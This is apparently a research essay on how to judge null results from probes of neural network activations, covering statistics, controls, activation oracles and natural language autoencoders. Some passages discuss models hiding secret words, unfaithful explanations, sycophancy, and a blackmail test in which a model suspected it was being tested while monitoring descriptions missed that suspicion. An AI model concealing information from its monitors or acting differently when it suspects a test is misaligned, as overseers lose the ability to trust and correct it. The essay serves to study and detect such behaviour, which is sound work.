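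These power figures come from the attended signal in the same seven people. If that signal was overestimated by chance, the true power was lower and the null result is weaker evidence of absence.

A purely within-category code gives a category-level probe nothing to detect, so the probe returns a positive result only by chance, and its power equals its false-positive rate. If that rate is 5%, the multiplier is 0.95/0.95 = 1, and a null result does not change the odds that item-specific information is absent.

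Usually a researcher does not know which form the information would take. Let q be the probability that the information, if present, is in a readable form and in the sampled activations. The multiplier becomes

q × (1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate) + (1 − q)

With q = 0.5 and 80 percent power for readable codes, the multiplier is about 0.61, so a null result favours absence by only 1.7 to 1. Even perfect power would lower the multiplier only to 0.5, or 2 to 1 in favour of absence. More data can increase power but not q.

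### Bayes factors and the assumed effect size

The odds calculation uses only whether a result was significant and ignores how close it came. In the EEG data that Barbosa and colleagues reanalysed, the pooled test for unattended tilts gave t = 1.55 (p = 0.06), while the test for tilts that people no longer needed gave a result almost exactly at chance (p = 0.48). If both tests had 80 percent power, the calculation would treat these two null results identically, as evidence for absence by 4.75 to 1.

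A Bayes factor uses the score itself. For a single assumed effect of d standard errors and an observed score of t standard errors, it is approximately

P(score | present) / P(score | absent) = exp(d × t − d²/2)

A one-sided test has 80 percent power when d is about 2.49. At that value, the result for unattended tilts favours *presence* by 2.1 to 1, and the result for tilts no longer needed favours absence by roughly 20 to 1. The 80 percent figure is only an illustration, since Barbosa and colleagues thought the real power was low.

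A null result from a weak test can also be substantial evidence of absence. If power is 32 percent, a score one standard error below baseline favours absence by 6.6 to 1, although the power calculation gives only 1.4 to 1. Dienes and Mclatchie (2017), in *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing*, make the general point that a null result may provide no evidence worth mentioning for absence when power is high, and substantial evidence when power is low.

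Researchers rarely know how large an effect to expect, so they usually average the probability of the data over a range of effects. The choice of range affects the answer. For a score exactly at baseline, treating all effects from zero to some maximum as equally plausible gives these results:

| Largest plausible effect, in standard errors | Support for absence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 4 | 3.2 to 1 |
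| 8 | 6.4 to 1 |

The data are the same in every row. Support for absence grows because the hypothesis of presence now includes large effects that the data clearly contradict. A researcher could therefore cross the conventional threshold of 3 just by assuming that a real effect might be very large.

Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, recommends basing the range on other data. For example, imagining a golf swing is unlikely to improve it more than real practice does, so the benefit of real practice can serve as the maximum. LaRocque and colleagues similarly based their range on their one-item task. But if the brain keeps only a few features of an unattended item active, the signal would be much weaker, and the maximum should be lower. That would have raised both of their Bayes factors for unattended directions (0.31 and 0.21), weakening the evidence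 for absence.

Dienes also warns against calculating power from the effect observed in the null result, because that figure depends entirely on the p-value and adds no information. LaRocque and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating power from the attended signal instead.

### Equivalence tests

Another approach is to show that any effect is too small to matter. In *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), the researcher chooses the smallest effect of interest, Δ, then uses one test to reject effects of Δ or more and another to reject effects of −Δ or less. If both tests succeed, the researcher concludes that the true effect lies between −Δ and Δ. With a 5 percent error rate, this happens exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval lies between −Δ and Δ.

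Suppose the animal-or-tool probe gets 163 of 320 trials right, or 51 percent. If the trials are independent, the 90 percent interval runs from about 46 to 56 percent, so the researcher can rule out an accuracy of 60 percent but not 55 percent. The researcher would need about 860 trials to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out 55 percent when the true accuracy is 50 percent. Ruling out 52 percent would take about 5,400 trials.

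Δ is hard to choose. Dienes notes that the smallest effect that matters may be the hardest part of a theory's predictions to specify, and no theory of short-term memory specifies how weak a signal can be and still preserve a direction of motion. Lakens suggests that researchers without a better basis for choosing set Δ to the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That makes the test feasible, but a smaller effect might still matter.

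Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) show in *Replication of null results* how much the choice of method can matter. A large project to repeat cancer experiments had tried to replicate 15 null results and counted 11 as successes because neither the original nor the repeat was significant. Pawel and colleagues reanalysed them with a generous Δ of 0.74 standard deviations. Only four pairs passed the equivalence test in both studies, and only one had a Bayes factor of at least 3 for absence in both. Most of the other pairs were inconclusive.

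The two methods can also disagree, because this kind of Bayes factor tests for an effect of exactly zero, while an equivalence test allows small effects. This matters for language models, where researchers can often generate huge test sets. On 50,000 independent trials, an accuracy of 50.7 percent is more than three standard errors above chance, yet well within a limit of two percentage points. The activations would then contain some category information, but very little that the probe can use.

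An equivalence test on a category probe also provides little evidence about items. In the earlier example of a weak shared code, the best possible accuracy was 54 percent for categories and 84 percent for the items within them. A researcher could correctly show that category accuracy was below 55 percent and still be wrong to conclude that the activations barely distinguished the items.

### How much data a probe needs

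Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, measured how many test examples are needed to detect a difference between two probing set-ups. Their measurements apply when a researcher reports that a probe did no better on a trained network than on a baseline, though detecting a signal above chance is a slightly different problem.

In one experiment, researchers added random noise to GloVe word vectors and tested whether a probe for past or present tense became detectably worse. With a noise variance of 0.1, 1,024 test examples were enough for 80 percent power. With a variance of 0.03, up to 16,384 were needed. In another experiment, the researchers compared GloVe with BERT on the same task. BERT was typically three to five percentage points more accurate, but 1,024 test examples were too few to show this reliably, while 4,096 were enough. A researcher with the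 smaller test set might have reported that the two were equally good.

Zhu and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the size of the training set. The researcher runs a small pilot, halves the difference between the two scores, and calculates how many examples would guarantee that each trained probe is within that distance of the best possible one. Because the guarantee is very cautious, the calculation gave between about 158,000 and 4.6 million examples for BERT and GloVe, depending on the pilot, when about 16,000 were enough in practice.

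The variety of the training data can matter more than the amount. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on between 10 and 590 conversations written by language models. The probes were for three properties: whether a situation was high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply followed the user's instruction. Checkervarty fitted each set of scores with the curve

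A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here A(n) is the AUROC after n training examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k controls the curve's steepness. The "half-gain size" m is the number of examples needed for half of the total improvement. The median m was 22 for high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for following instructions.

The instruction probes needed more examples because the concept covers several dissimilar kinds of failure, such as refusing without good reason or contradicting a document the user supplied. Within each kind of conversation, the median half-gain size was only 7 to 11 for all three concepts. But when Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind and tested it on the others, the AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations and 0.80 for instructions. With real conversations, these scores fell to 0.87 and 0.59.

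A score of 0.59 could easily be mistaken for a null result in a small study. But the same type of probe scored 0.98 on instruction-following when Checkervarty trained it on data like the test data. The information was therefore present in a form this type of probe could use, but a probe trained on one kind of conversation did not learn to find it in the others.

Adding more data of the same sort may not help either. When the models writing the conversations received only a general description of instruction-following, the resulting probes still averaged only 0.71 after 590 examples. A probe's learning curve can therefore level off because of limits in its training data, even when the activations contain much more information.

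### Strong evidence or "not established"?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, calls one failed probe "poor evidence" that information is absent, and compares a simple probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but an adult might succeed where the child fails. Yetman therefore recommends trying many different probes. If all of them fail, Yetman considers this "strong (though defeasible) evidence" that the information is not there.

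In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) takes the stricter view that a negative result supports only the conclusion "not established". Eftekharizadeh tested whether language models use the real cause of an answer when they explain it, by adding a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, but their explanations almost never mentioned the expert. Three methods for detecting the added sentence's influence on the explanations all failed their controls in these models.

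Eftekharizadeh did not conclude that the explanations were independent of the cue, because the cue might have influenced them through a different set of directions, a nonlinear code, a recoded version of the cue or parts of the network that the study did not test. On this view, several failed tests with different controls justify concluding that the evidence does not establish an influence, but not that the cue had no influence in the model.

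The two positions conflict less than they seem to, partly because Yetman is discussing whether an activation contains information, while Eftekharizadeh is discussing whether the model uses it. In one of Eftekharizadeh's models, activations predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95, so the information was clearly present, though the model had not been shown to use it.

"Strong though defeasible" describes how far the evidence should shift the odds, while "not established" describes whether a researcher may state a conclusion from that evidence. Odds of 5 to 1 for absence are real evidence, but many researchers would want more before stating that something is absent.

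Still, if a null result is more likely when the information is absent than when it is present, then by Bayes' rule it lowers the odds of presence. The claim that a negative result supports *only* "not established" is therefore too strong if taken literally. Eftekharizadeh's caution is better understood as being about how much the odds should fall, which nobody can say because nobody knows how likely the untested routes are. The expected influence was also small, which makes a miss more likely.

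Yetman's position is also limited when behaviour already shows that a system has the information, as it did in the memory experiments. Failed probes can then make one location or format less likely, which makes the others more likely, but they cannot make it likely that the whole system lacks the information.

Yetman and Eftekharizadeh disagree about what to conclude when one probe out of many succeeds. Yetman holds that one success by a carefully selected probe is enough to show that the information can be decoded. Eftekharizadeh objects to replacing each failed method with another until one works, and would not treat that eventual success as evidence. Trying many probes does raise the risk of a false positive. If the information is absent and a researcher tries 20 independent probes, each with a 5 percent false-positive rate, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will appear to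 succeed.

The researcher could test the successful probe again on new data, or require stronger evidence from all 20 probes. If each probe had a false-positive rate of 0.25 percent, the chance of any false positive would stay below 5 percent. But a probe with 80 percent power would drop to 37 percent, so each failure would be weaker evidence of absence.

### When failed probes share a blind spot

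If the probes' failures are independent, the researcher can multiply their effects on the odds. Often they are not, because one mistaken premise can make every probe fail. The results below assume that random errors are independent and that the probes have 80 percent power for codes they can read, a 5 percent false-positive rate and a 20 percent chance of being unable to read the relevant code at all.

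| Failed probes | Odds for absence, starting from even odds |
|---|---|
| One probe | 2.7 to 1 |
| Five probes with the same blind spot | 5.0 to 1 |
| Two probes with independent blind spots | 7.4 to 1 |
| Five probes with no blind spot | About 2,400 to 1 |

Two suitably different probes provide more evidence of absence than five similar ones, because similar probes can all miss the same information. If there is a 20 percent chance that all of them would miss information that is present, even a thousand null results could not raise the odds of absence above 5 to 1.

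In the early memory experiments, the EEG study added a second kind of recording but, like the brain-scan study, used category-level probes. The two null results together were therefore no better than one at ruling out item-specific activity.

The item-level experiment avoided this problem, but its main probe was trained only on attended items, so it could have missed unattended items stored in a different format or location. Both kinds of trial gave null results. For a half-strength signal, multiplying the odds from the two results gives about 16 to 1 in favor of absence, if we ignore that the same seven people provided both. If there were a 30 percent chance that unattended items were stored differently, the combined odds would be only 2.9 to 1. The whole-brain search hardly changes these odds, since it failed to detect the attended items too.

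Two linear probes trained on the same layer and tested on the same sentences will often share random errors, so a second null result adds little evidence that the information is absent. Testing on new sentences helps, but both probes will still fail if neither can detect how the information is encoded.

Checkervarty's transfer test can help us judge whether probes trained on different kinds of examples are likely to be redundant. If a probe trained on one kind works almost perfectly on the others, training a second probe on another kind probably adds little variety. If transfer is poor, the two probes may cover different cases. With either result, the probes could still all miss a kind of example that is absent from the training data.

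## Controls that make a null result informative

Several probes that miss the same information provide little more evidence than one, so a researcher who gets a null result should add controls that could expose different mistakes. Suppose again that the animal-or-tool probe has scored 51 percent. The first controls can use the activations the researcher already has, but most of the later ones need new experiments.

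### Testing for items directly

The first control is to train an item-level probe within one category, for example to tell the eight animals apart. If this probe succeeds on new photographs or sentences, the activations contain item-specific information, regardless of the category probe's result. If it fails, it may have had too little data, since it has only 20 presentations of each animal, while the category probe had 160 of each category. A linear item probe would also miss a nonlinear code.

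A similarity test needs no training and only two presentations of each item, so it can work when there are too few examples to train an item probe. The researcher measures how similar the activations are for two presentations of the same animal and for presentations of two different animals, much as Kim and colleagues did with pictures. If the same-animal pairs are reliably more similar, the activations distinguish the animals.

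A large shared component can make the difference between same-animal and different-animal similarity look tiny. Suppose every animal's activation has a shared part of length 10 and a unique part of length 1, with all these parts at right angles to each other. Ignoring noise, the cosine similarity is 1 for the same animal and 100/101, or 0.99, for two different animals. If the researcher first subtracts the average over all eight animals, the two similarities become 1 and −0.14. Even then, noise in thousands of irrelevant directions can hide a signal that a trained probe would find. Same-animal pairs can also be similar because they share a photograph or a recording session, so the two activations in each pair should come from different photographs and sessions.

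### Splitting the data in more than one way

Researchers should report the category probe's score separately for new occurrences of trained items and for held-out items. If the probe scores high on the trained items but at chance on the held-out ones, this suggests that the items have unrelated codes, and therefore that the activations distinguish at least some items within a category.

An item probe cannot be tested on items left out of its training, but the researcher can hold out everything else that might identify them. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, every copy of the model contributed to both the training and the test data, so the probes may have recognised particular copies instead of the hidden word each copy carried. The researchers therefore also trained probes under one set of conditions and tested them under others, often on different copies, and the probes transferred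 broadly.

If the researcher trained the probe in a different condition, such as on attended items, the next control is to train a new probe in the condition of interest. If the new probe succeeds where the first one failed, the code differs between the conditions. If both fail, the researcher still has to show that the new probe could have worked. This control also requires reliable labels in the condition of interest, and sometimes those labels are in doubt.

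### Adding a signal of known strength

A positive control shows whether a test could have found the information if it were present. LaRocque and colleagues tried to show this with their uninformative cue. A positive control is most useful when its signal is about as strong as the one the researcher is looking for, because a probe that easily detects a word in the current sentence might miss a faint trace of a word from ten sentences earlier.

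The researcher can create weaker signals. They first measure the difference between the average "horse" and "cow" activations in a condition where the probe works. They then take activations from the condition that gave the null result, randomly label half of them "horse" and half "cow", add the corresponding signal to each at a chosen strength, and repeat the analysis.

Suppose "horse" and "cow" are 2 noise units apart in the positive control, so that the best accuracy is 84 percent. With 160 test trials, the probe must get 91 right to pass the usual 5 percent test. If the probe already knows the right direction, it will pass with these probabilities:

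| Strength of the added signal | Expected accuracy | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 69% | Over 99% |
| A quarter | 60% | 80% |
| An eighth | 55% | 34% |

A null result would then be good evidence that there is no signal in the same format with at least a quarter of the control's strength. It would not rule out a signal in another direction, because the control tests only the direction the researcher chose for the artificial signal.

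Detection also depends on which layer is probed. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added 58 concepts at graded strengths to layer 12 of the language model Qwen3-8B. They then tried to recover the concepts with a natural language autoencoder, a system that describes activations in words. They had trained the system on layer 24, but it named the added concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. A test that adds the signal at the probed layer may therefore overestimate the chance of detecting information that enters the model earlier.

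### Searching other layers, positions and kinds of probe

Bazzani and Mossing also tested models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. For six of the words, their system again recovered the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, so a null result at layer 24 alone would have been misleading.

Averaging over many positions in the text can make a signal easier or harder to detect, depending on how many of those positions contain it. If the noise is independent, averaging over 16 positions divides it by 4. A signal present at all 16 then becomes four times easier to detect, but a signal present at only one is divided by 16 and becomes four times harder to detect. Bazzani and Mossing found both patterns. Their system mentioned secret words mostly at the start of the model's reply, and wider averages made recovery worse. When a model had invented a fact,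 signs of this appeared throughout the invented passage, and averaging helped until the window grew longer than the passage.

A researcher can also try a probe that multiplies pairs of inputs or has a small nonlinear layer, which could detect codes like the diamond. Such probes usually need more data. A researcher who tries many layers, positions and probes should confirm any success on new data.

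### Ruling out false positives

Finer probes can succeed for trivial reasons, so researchers often compare them with control tasks. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task that assigns each word a random label. Their linear probe for parts of speech had a selectivity of 26 percentage points. Barez and colleagues still recommend the measure in their 2026 survey.

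*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that control tasks give each word one fixed label, which removes the ambiguity of real language, where "walk" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probe was applied to an untrained network, so accuracy on the control task depends on the network as well as the probe.

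A probe can learn a random label for each word only if the activations distinguish the words. A high score on new occurrences of those words is therefore evidence of item-specific information, although it is a reason for caution about a claimed category code. A suitable control for an item probe is instead to shuffle the labels of individual occurrences. If the score does not then fall to chance, the analysis has probably leaked information from the training data into the test data.

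Another control is to run the item probe on an untrained network, whose activations can still distinguish "horse" from "cow" because the two words have different input vectors. If the probe does equally well on trained and untrained networks, training may have contributed nothing to the probe's success. But the information is still present, and a trained network may use it.

The item probe may also be detecting only the current word. Researchers can address this by testing it at a later word that is the same in every sentence, or by comparing it with a classifier that uses only the text. In one comparison, a small language model processed about 4,000 invented records of login sessions, in which three failed attempts locked the account. A linear probe identified the state of the session 88.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.9 percent for a text-only classifier. The activations helped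 more when the answer depended on the order of events. The probe scored 80.8 percent on those cases, where no method that ignored order could have scored above 60.4 percent.

That good average hid a null result in the ambiguous cases, where the probe distinguished accounts with two failed attempts from locked accounts only 50.8 percent of the time. Either the model had miscounted or the probe's answers were random. If the activations contained a wrong count, two new probes trained on separate halves of the data should have made the same mistakes, but they agreed on only 34 percent of the original probe's errors. This is evidence against a clear but wrong count, but it doesn't rule out a weakly encoded count, because two probes trained on too little data would also disagree.

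The result of a text baseline depends on how capable its reader is. A language model computes its activations from the text and its weights, so a reader with the text and a copy of the model could always match the probe. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's age group, native language or historical period. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was much more accurate from the text alone.

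### Changing the activations

If an item probe succeeds, the researcher can erase the information to test whether it affects behaviour. For eight animals, LEACE would remove at most seven directions from a layer and make all eight average activations the same. The researcher then runs the rest of the model and checks whether it still answers questions about the horse correctly. Any large change can damage a model, so the researcher should also make an equally large change in random directions for comparison.

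After a category-level null result, the researcher can erase any remaining difference between the average animal and the average tool. If the model still treats the horse and the cow differently, its behaviour depends on something outside the erased direction. That information might come from another word or layer, so this result does not show that the activation under study contains it. If erasing the directions that distinguish individual items has no effect, the model may have another copy of the information or may recompute it.

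Changing information often reveals more than removing it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied Claude Opus 4.6 as it wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A description of the model's activations suggested that it was planning to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at the end of the first line. When they added it at sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. But the steering succeeded only about half the time and sometimes produced odd sentences.

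Interventions can also give misleading null results. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the activation instead of adding a difference to it, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer that earlier work had linked to planning.

### Readouts that use words

A probe can choose only among the labels its designer provides. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) avoided this limit by training one language model (the reader) to answer questions about another model's activations. In one test, the other model played one of 25 scientists. The reader received activations only from the user's messages, while GPT-4 received the whole dialogue. The reader identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4. On an easier list that mixed scientists, politicians and fictional characters, its advantage was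 only 2.7 points. The activations were therefore most useful for distinguishing items within a category. However, today's models would provide a stronger text baseline than GPT-4.

Later readers of this kind, called activation oracles, have had mixed results. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes an informal test in which an oracle identified two of a model's three factual errors, but asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what could be learned from the input text.

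In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave a model either a complete puzzle or one missing a crucial fact, and inserted the same neutral phrase into its reasoning in both cases. They then gave the oracle the activations for that phrase and asked whether information was missing. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It also failed to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, often replying "10" or "12" even when the correct answer was −8369.

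Some failures depend on how the answers are scored. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that an oracle with an accuracy of 0.50 at detecting sycophancy had an AUC of 0.83. It almost always answered "no", but it gave "yes" a higher probability when the model was being sycophantic. They attribute the earlier failure to detect sycophancy largely to this bias toward "no". But Jakkli and colleagues had already reported AUCs of 0.60 at best, and the bias should affect those AUCs only if they were calculated from the yes-or-no answers alone.

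An oracle can also fail to report information it has received. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, an ordinary oracle named the hidden word of the most cooperative models 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on models with a different hidden word scored 71 percent, and those trained on models with the same word scored 35 percent. Linear probes could still identify the word from the failing oracles' own activations. Undoing the extra training in layers 18 to 23 made the oracles much more likely to name it, so the fault was in how they turned the information into an answer.

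A natural language autoencoder needs no question. One language model describes an activation h in a short text z, and another uses only that text to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of ĥ) / (average error of always using the mean activation)

The systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, which leaves 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained. Information about an item could easily be in that remainder. Even if it is not, a detail that accounts for 1 percent of the variance can raise the score by at most 0.01, so training only weakly rewards the system for mentioning it.

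Natural language autoencoders can recover specific items. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied them to three models whose secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow". At positions where the text was identical for all three models, and so could not reveal the word, the descriptions named the model's own word 12 to 25 percent of the time and another model's word at most 2.8 percent of the time. The correct word appeared in only a minority of descriptions, so a researcher who read only one position would usually have missed it.

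Finer distinctions are harder to detect. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether descriptions matched their activations by converting the descriptions back into activations. The correct description matched better than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It matched better than versions with one false claim inserted in only 60.2 percent of 35 comparisons, about 1.5 standard errors above chance. The test also assumed that the original descriptions were true, although these systems often invent details.

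Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a clear false negative. In a test of whether Claude would use blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions mentioned this suspicion less often than the model's replies did. The researchers had read only 50 positions in each long reply, yet even the descriptions at positions next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

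Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why a description might omit something: the information is not in the activation, training does not reward mentioning it, or the system has not yet learned to report it. An omission alone does not show which reason applies. It is better evidence of absence if the same system reliably names the item when a researcher adds it to the activation at the expected strength.

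### Does the model hold a secret word?

Researchers can combine these controls to study a model that claims to have chosen a secret word. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) asked language models to host the word-guessing game. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into separate branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the clues. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the other candidates. Revealing the secret early counted as a failure. The researchers also had models play a patient with a hidden diagnosis. They ran 50 conversations for each combination of model and set-up. The pass rates for the four models were as follows.

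| Set-up | Hangman | Hidden diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Hidden reasoning kept between turns | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The last two rows are positive controls, and in Hangman they show that the models could pass if they had a record of the word. The control failed for one model, Qwen3-32B, in the diagnosis task. The model passed 12 percent of the time in ordinary chat and only 16 percent with its reasoning kept, partly because it tended to reveal the diagnosis. Its low score in ordinary chat is therefore not evidence that it had not selected a diagnosis.

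Baldelli and colleagues also argue that an agent that has only the public conversation cannot both keep a secret and always answer consistently. Suppose the clues fit both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses J. The correct reply depends on the word, but the conversation is the same in both cases, so the agent must respond the same way (or with the same probabilities) and cannot be right for both words.

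This proof assumes that the agent could have chosen either word. A model whose weights always led it to choose "jazz" could answer correctly without private notes. The models with trained-in secret words are like this, since they don't need a record of the word in the conversation. The proof therefore rules out only remembering a free choice that left no trace.

The same reasoning limits what a probe could find. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) told a model to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When the model was later asked for its choice, its answers were spread across the ten options. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the model gave that option a probability of about 99.9 percent.

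Apart from small rounding differences, the activations at "DONE" are identical every time the model processes the same conversation. If branches from one conversation reveal different words, those activations cannot have determined the revealed word. No probe could predict it more accurately than always guessing the most common answer, which would be right 10 percent of the time if all ten words are equally likely. Branching therefore gives strong evidence of absence without a probe. But this evidence applies only to the word the model reveals. A model trained to conceal its word might name others at random, so the activations could still encode the concealed word.

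To look for a word at "DONE", a researcher could list the eight animals and eight tools, ask the model to choose one secretly, and vary the wording and order across several hundred prompts, since repeating one prompt would only reproduce the same activation. For each prompt, the researcher would ask for the word once in each of many separate branches, because in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* the model stuck to its answer about 99 percent of the time after giving it. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar game of twenty questions, in which a special user can ask for the number of the chosen word.

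The positive control would use the same prompt, except that it would include the secret word. The reply should still be just "DONE", because a longer one might reveal the word. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tests for such leaks by telling a model to hide a secret word while writing a story, then having models guess the word from the story.

The researcher would use the positive control to train a category probe to distinguish animals from tools, an item probe to distinguish the eight animals from one another, and a matching item probe for the tools. The researcher would test these probes on new wordings, then on prompts where the model made its own choice, labeling each prompt with the word the model most often revealed. If enough prompts led to a consistent choice, the researcher could also train an item probe on them. A probe for "keeping a secret" would be less useful, since it might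 detect only the instruction to keep one.

A word stated in the prompt may leave a stronger or different trace than a word the model chooses, so the researcher should also test weaker versions of the stated-word signal and models that were trained to know a word. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a way to check that such models have learned their words, by comparing how clearly their hints point to the word with how clearly an ordinary model's hints do when the word is in its prompt. The researcher should also test whether a text baseline can predict the choice from the order of the list, in case the model favours the first word.

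The results would support different conclusions:

| Words revealed in the branches | Probe results at "DONE" | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | Item probe finds it, whatever the category probe finds | The activations already point to the word, but an intervention is needed to show that the model uses them |
| Same word | Both probes fail, but detect weak control signals | No sign of the word in this form at this point; the model may work it out when asked |
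| Different words | Both probes fail, but detect weak control signals | The model had not settled on the word it later reveals |
| Different words | Category probe succeeds, item probe fails | The model may favour animals or tools without having chosen a word |
| Different words | Item probe consistently finds one word | The model may be concealing its word, or the probe may be reading the order of the list |
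| Either | Both probes fail, even on the control | No conclusion about whether the model holds a word |

For the first row, the researcher could add the difference between "horse" and "cow" at "DONE" and check whether the model then reveals the other animal and changes its answers about both candidates.

### Reporting a null result

A report of a null result should state what the probe looked for, where it looked and how weak a signal it could have detected. For the earlier test of "horse" against "cow", a suitable report would be: "At layer 18, on the last word of the sentence, a linear probe distinguished 'horse' from 'cow' in 81 of 160 new sentences (51 percent; 90 percent interval, 44 to 57). The probe had an 80 percent chance of detecting a signal a quarter as strong as our positive control. We therefore found no evidence of a code of that strength and format here, but we cannot rule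 out a weaker signal, a different format or another location."
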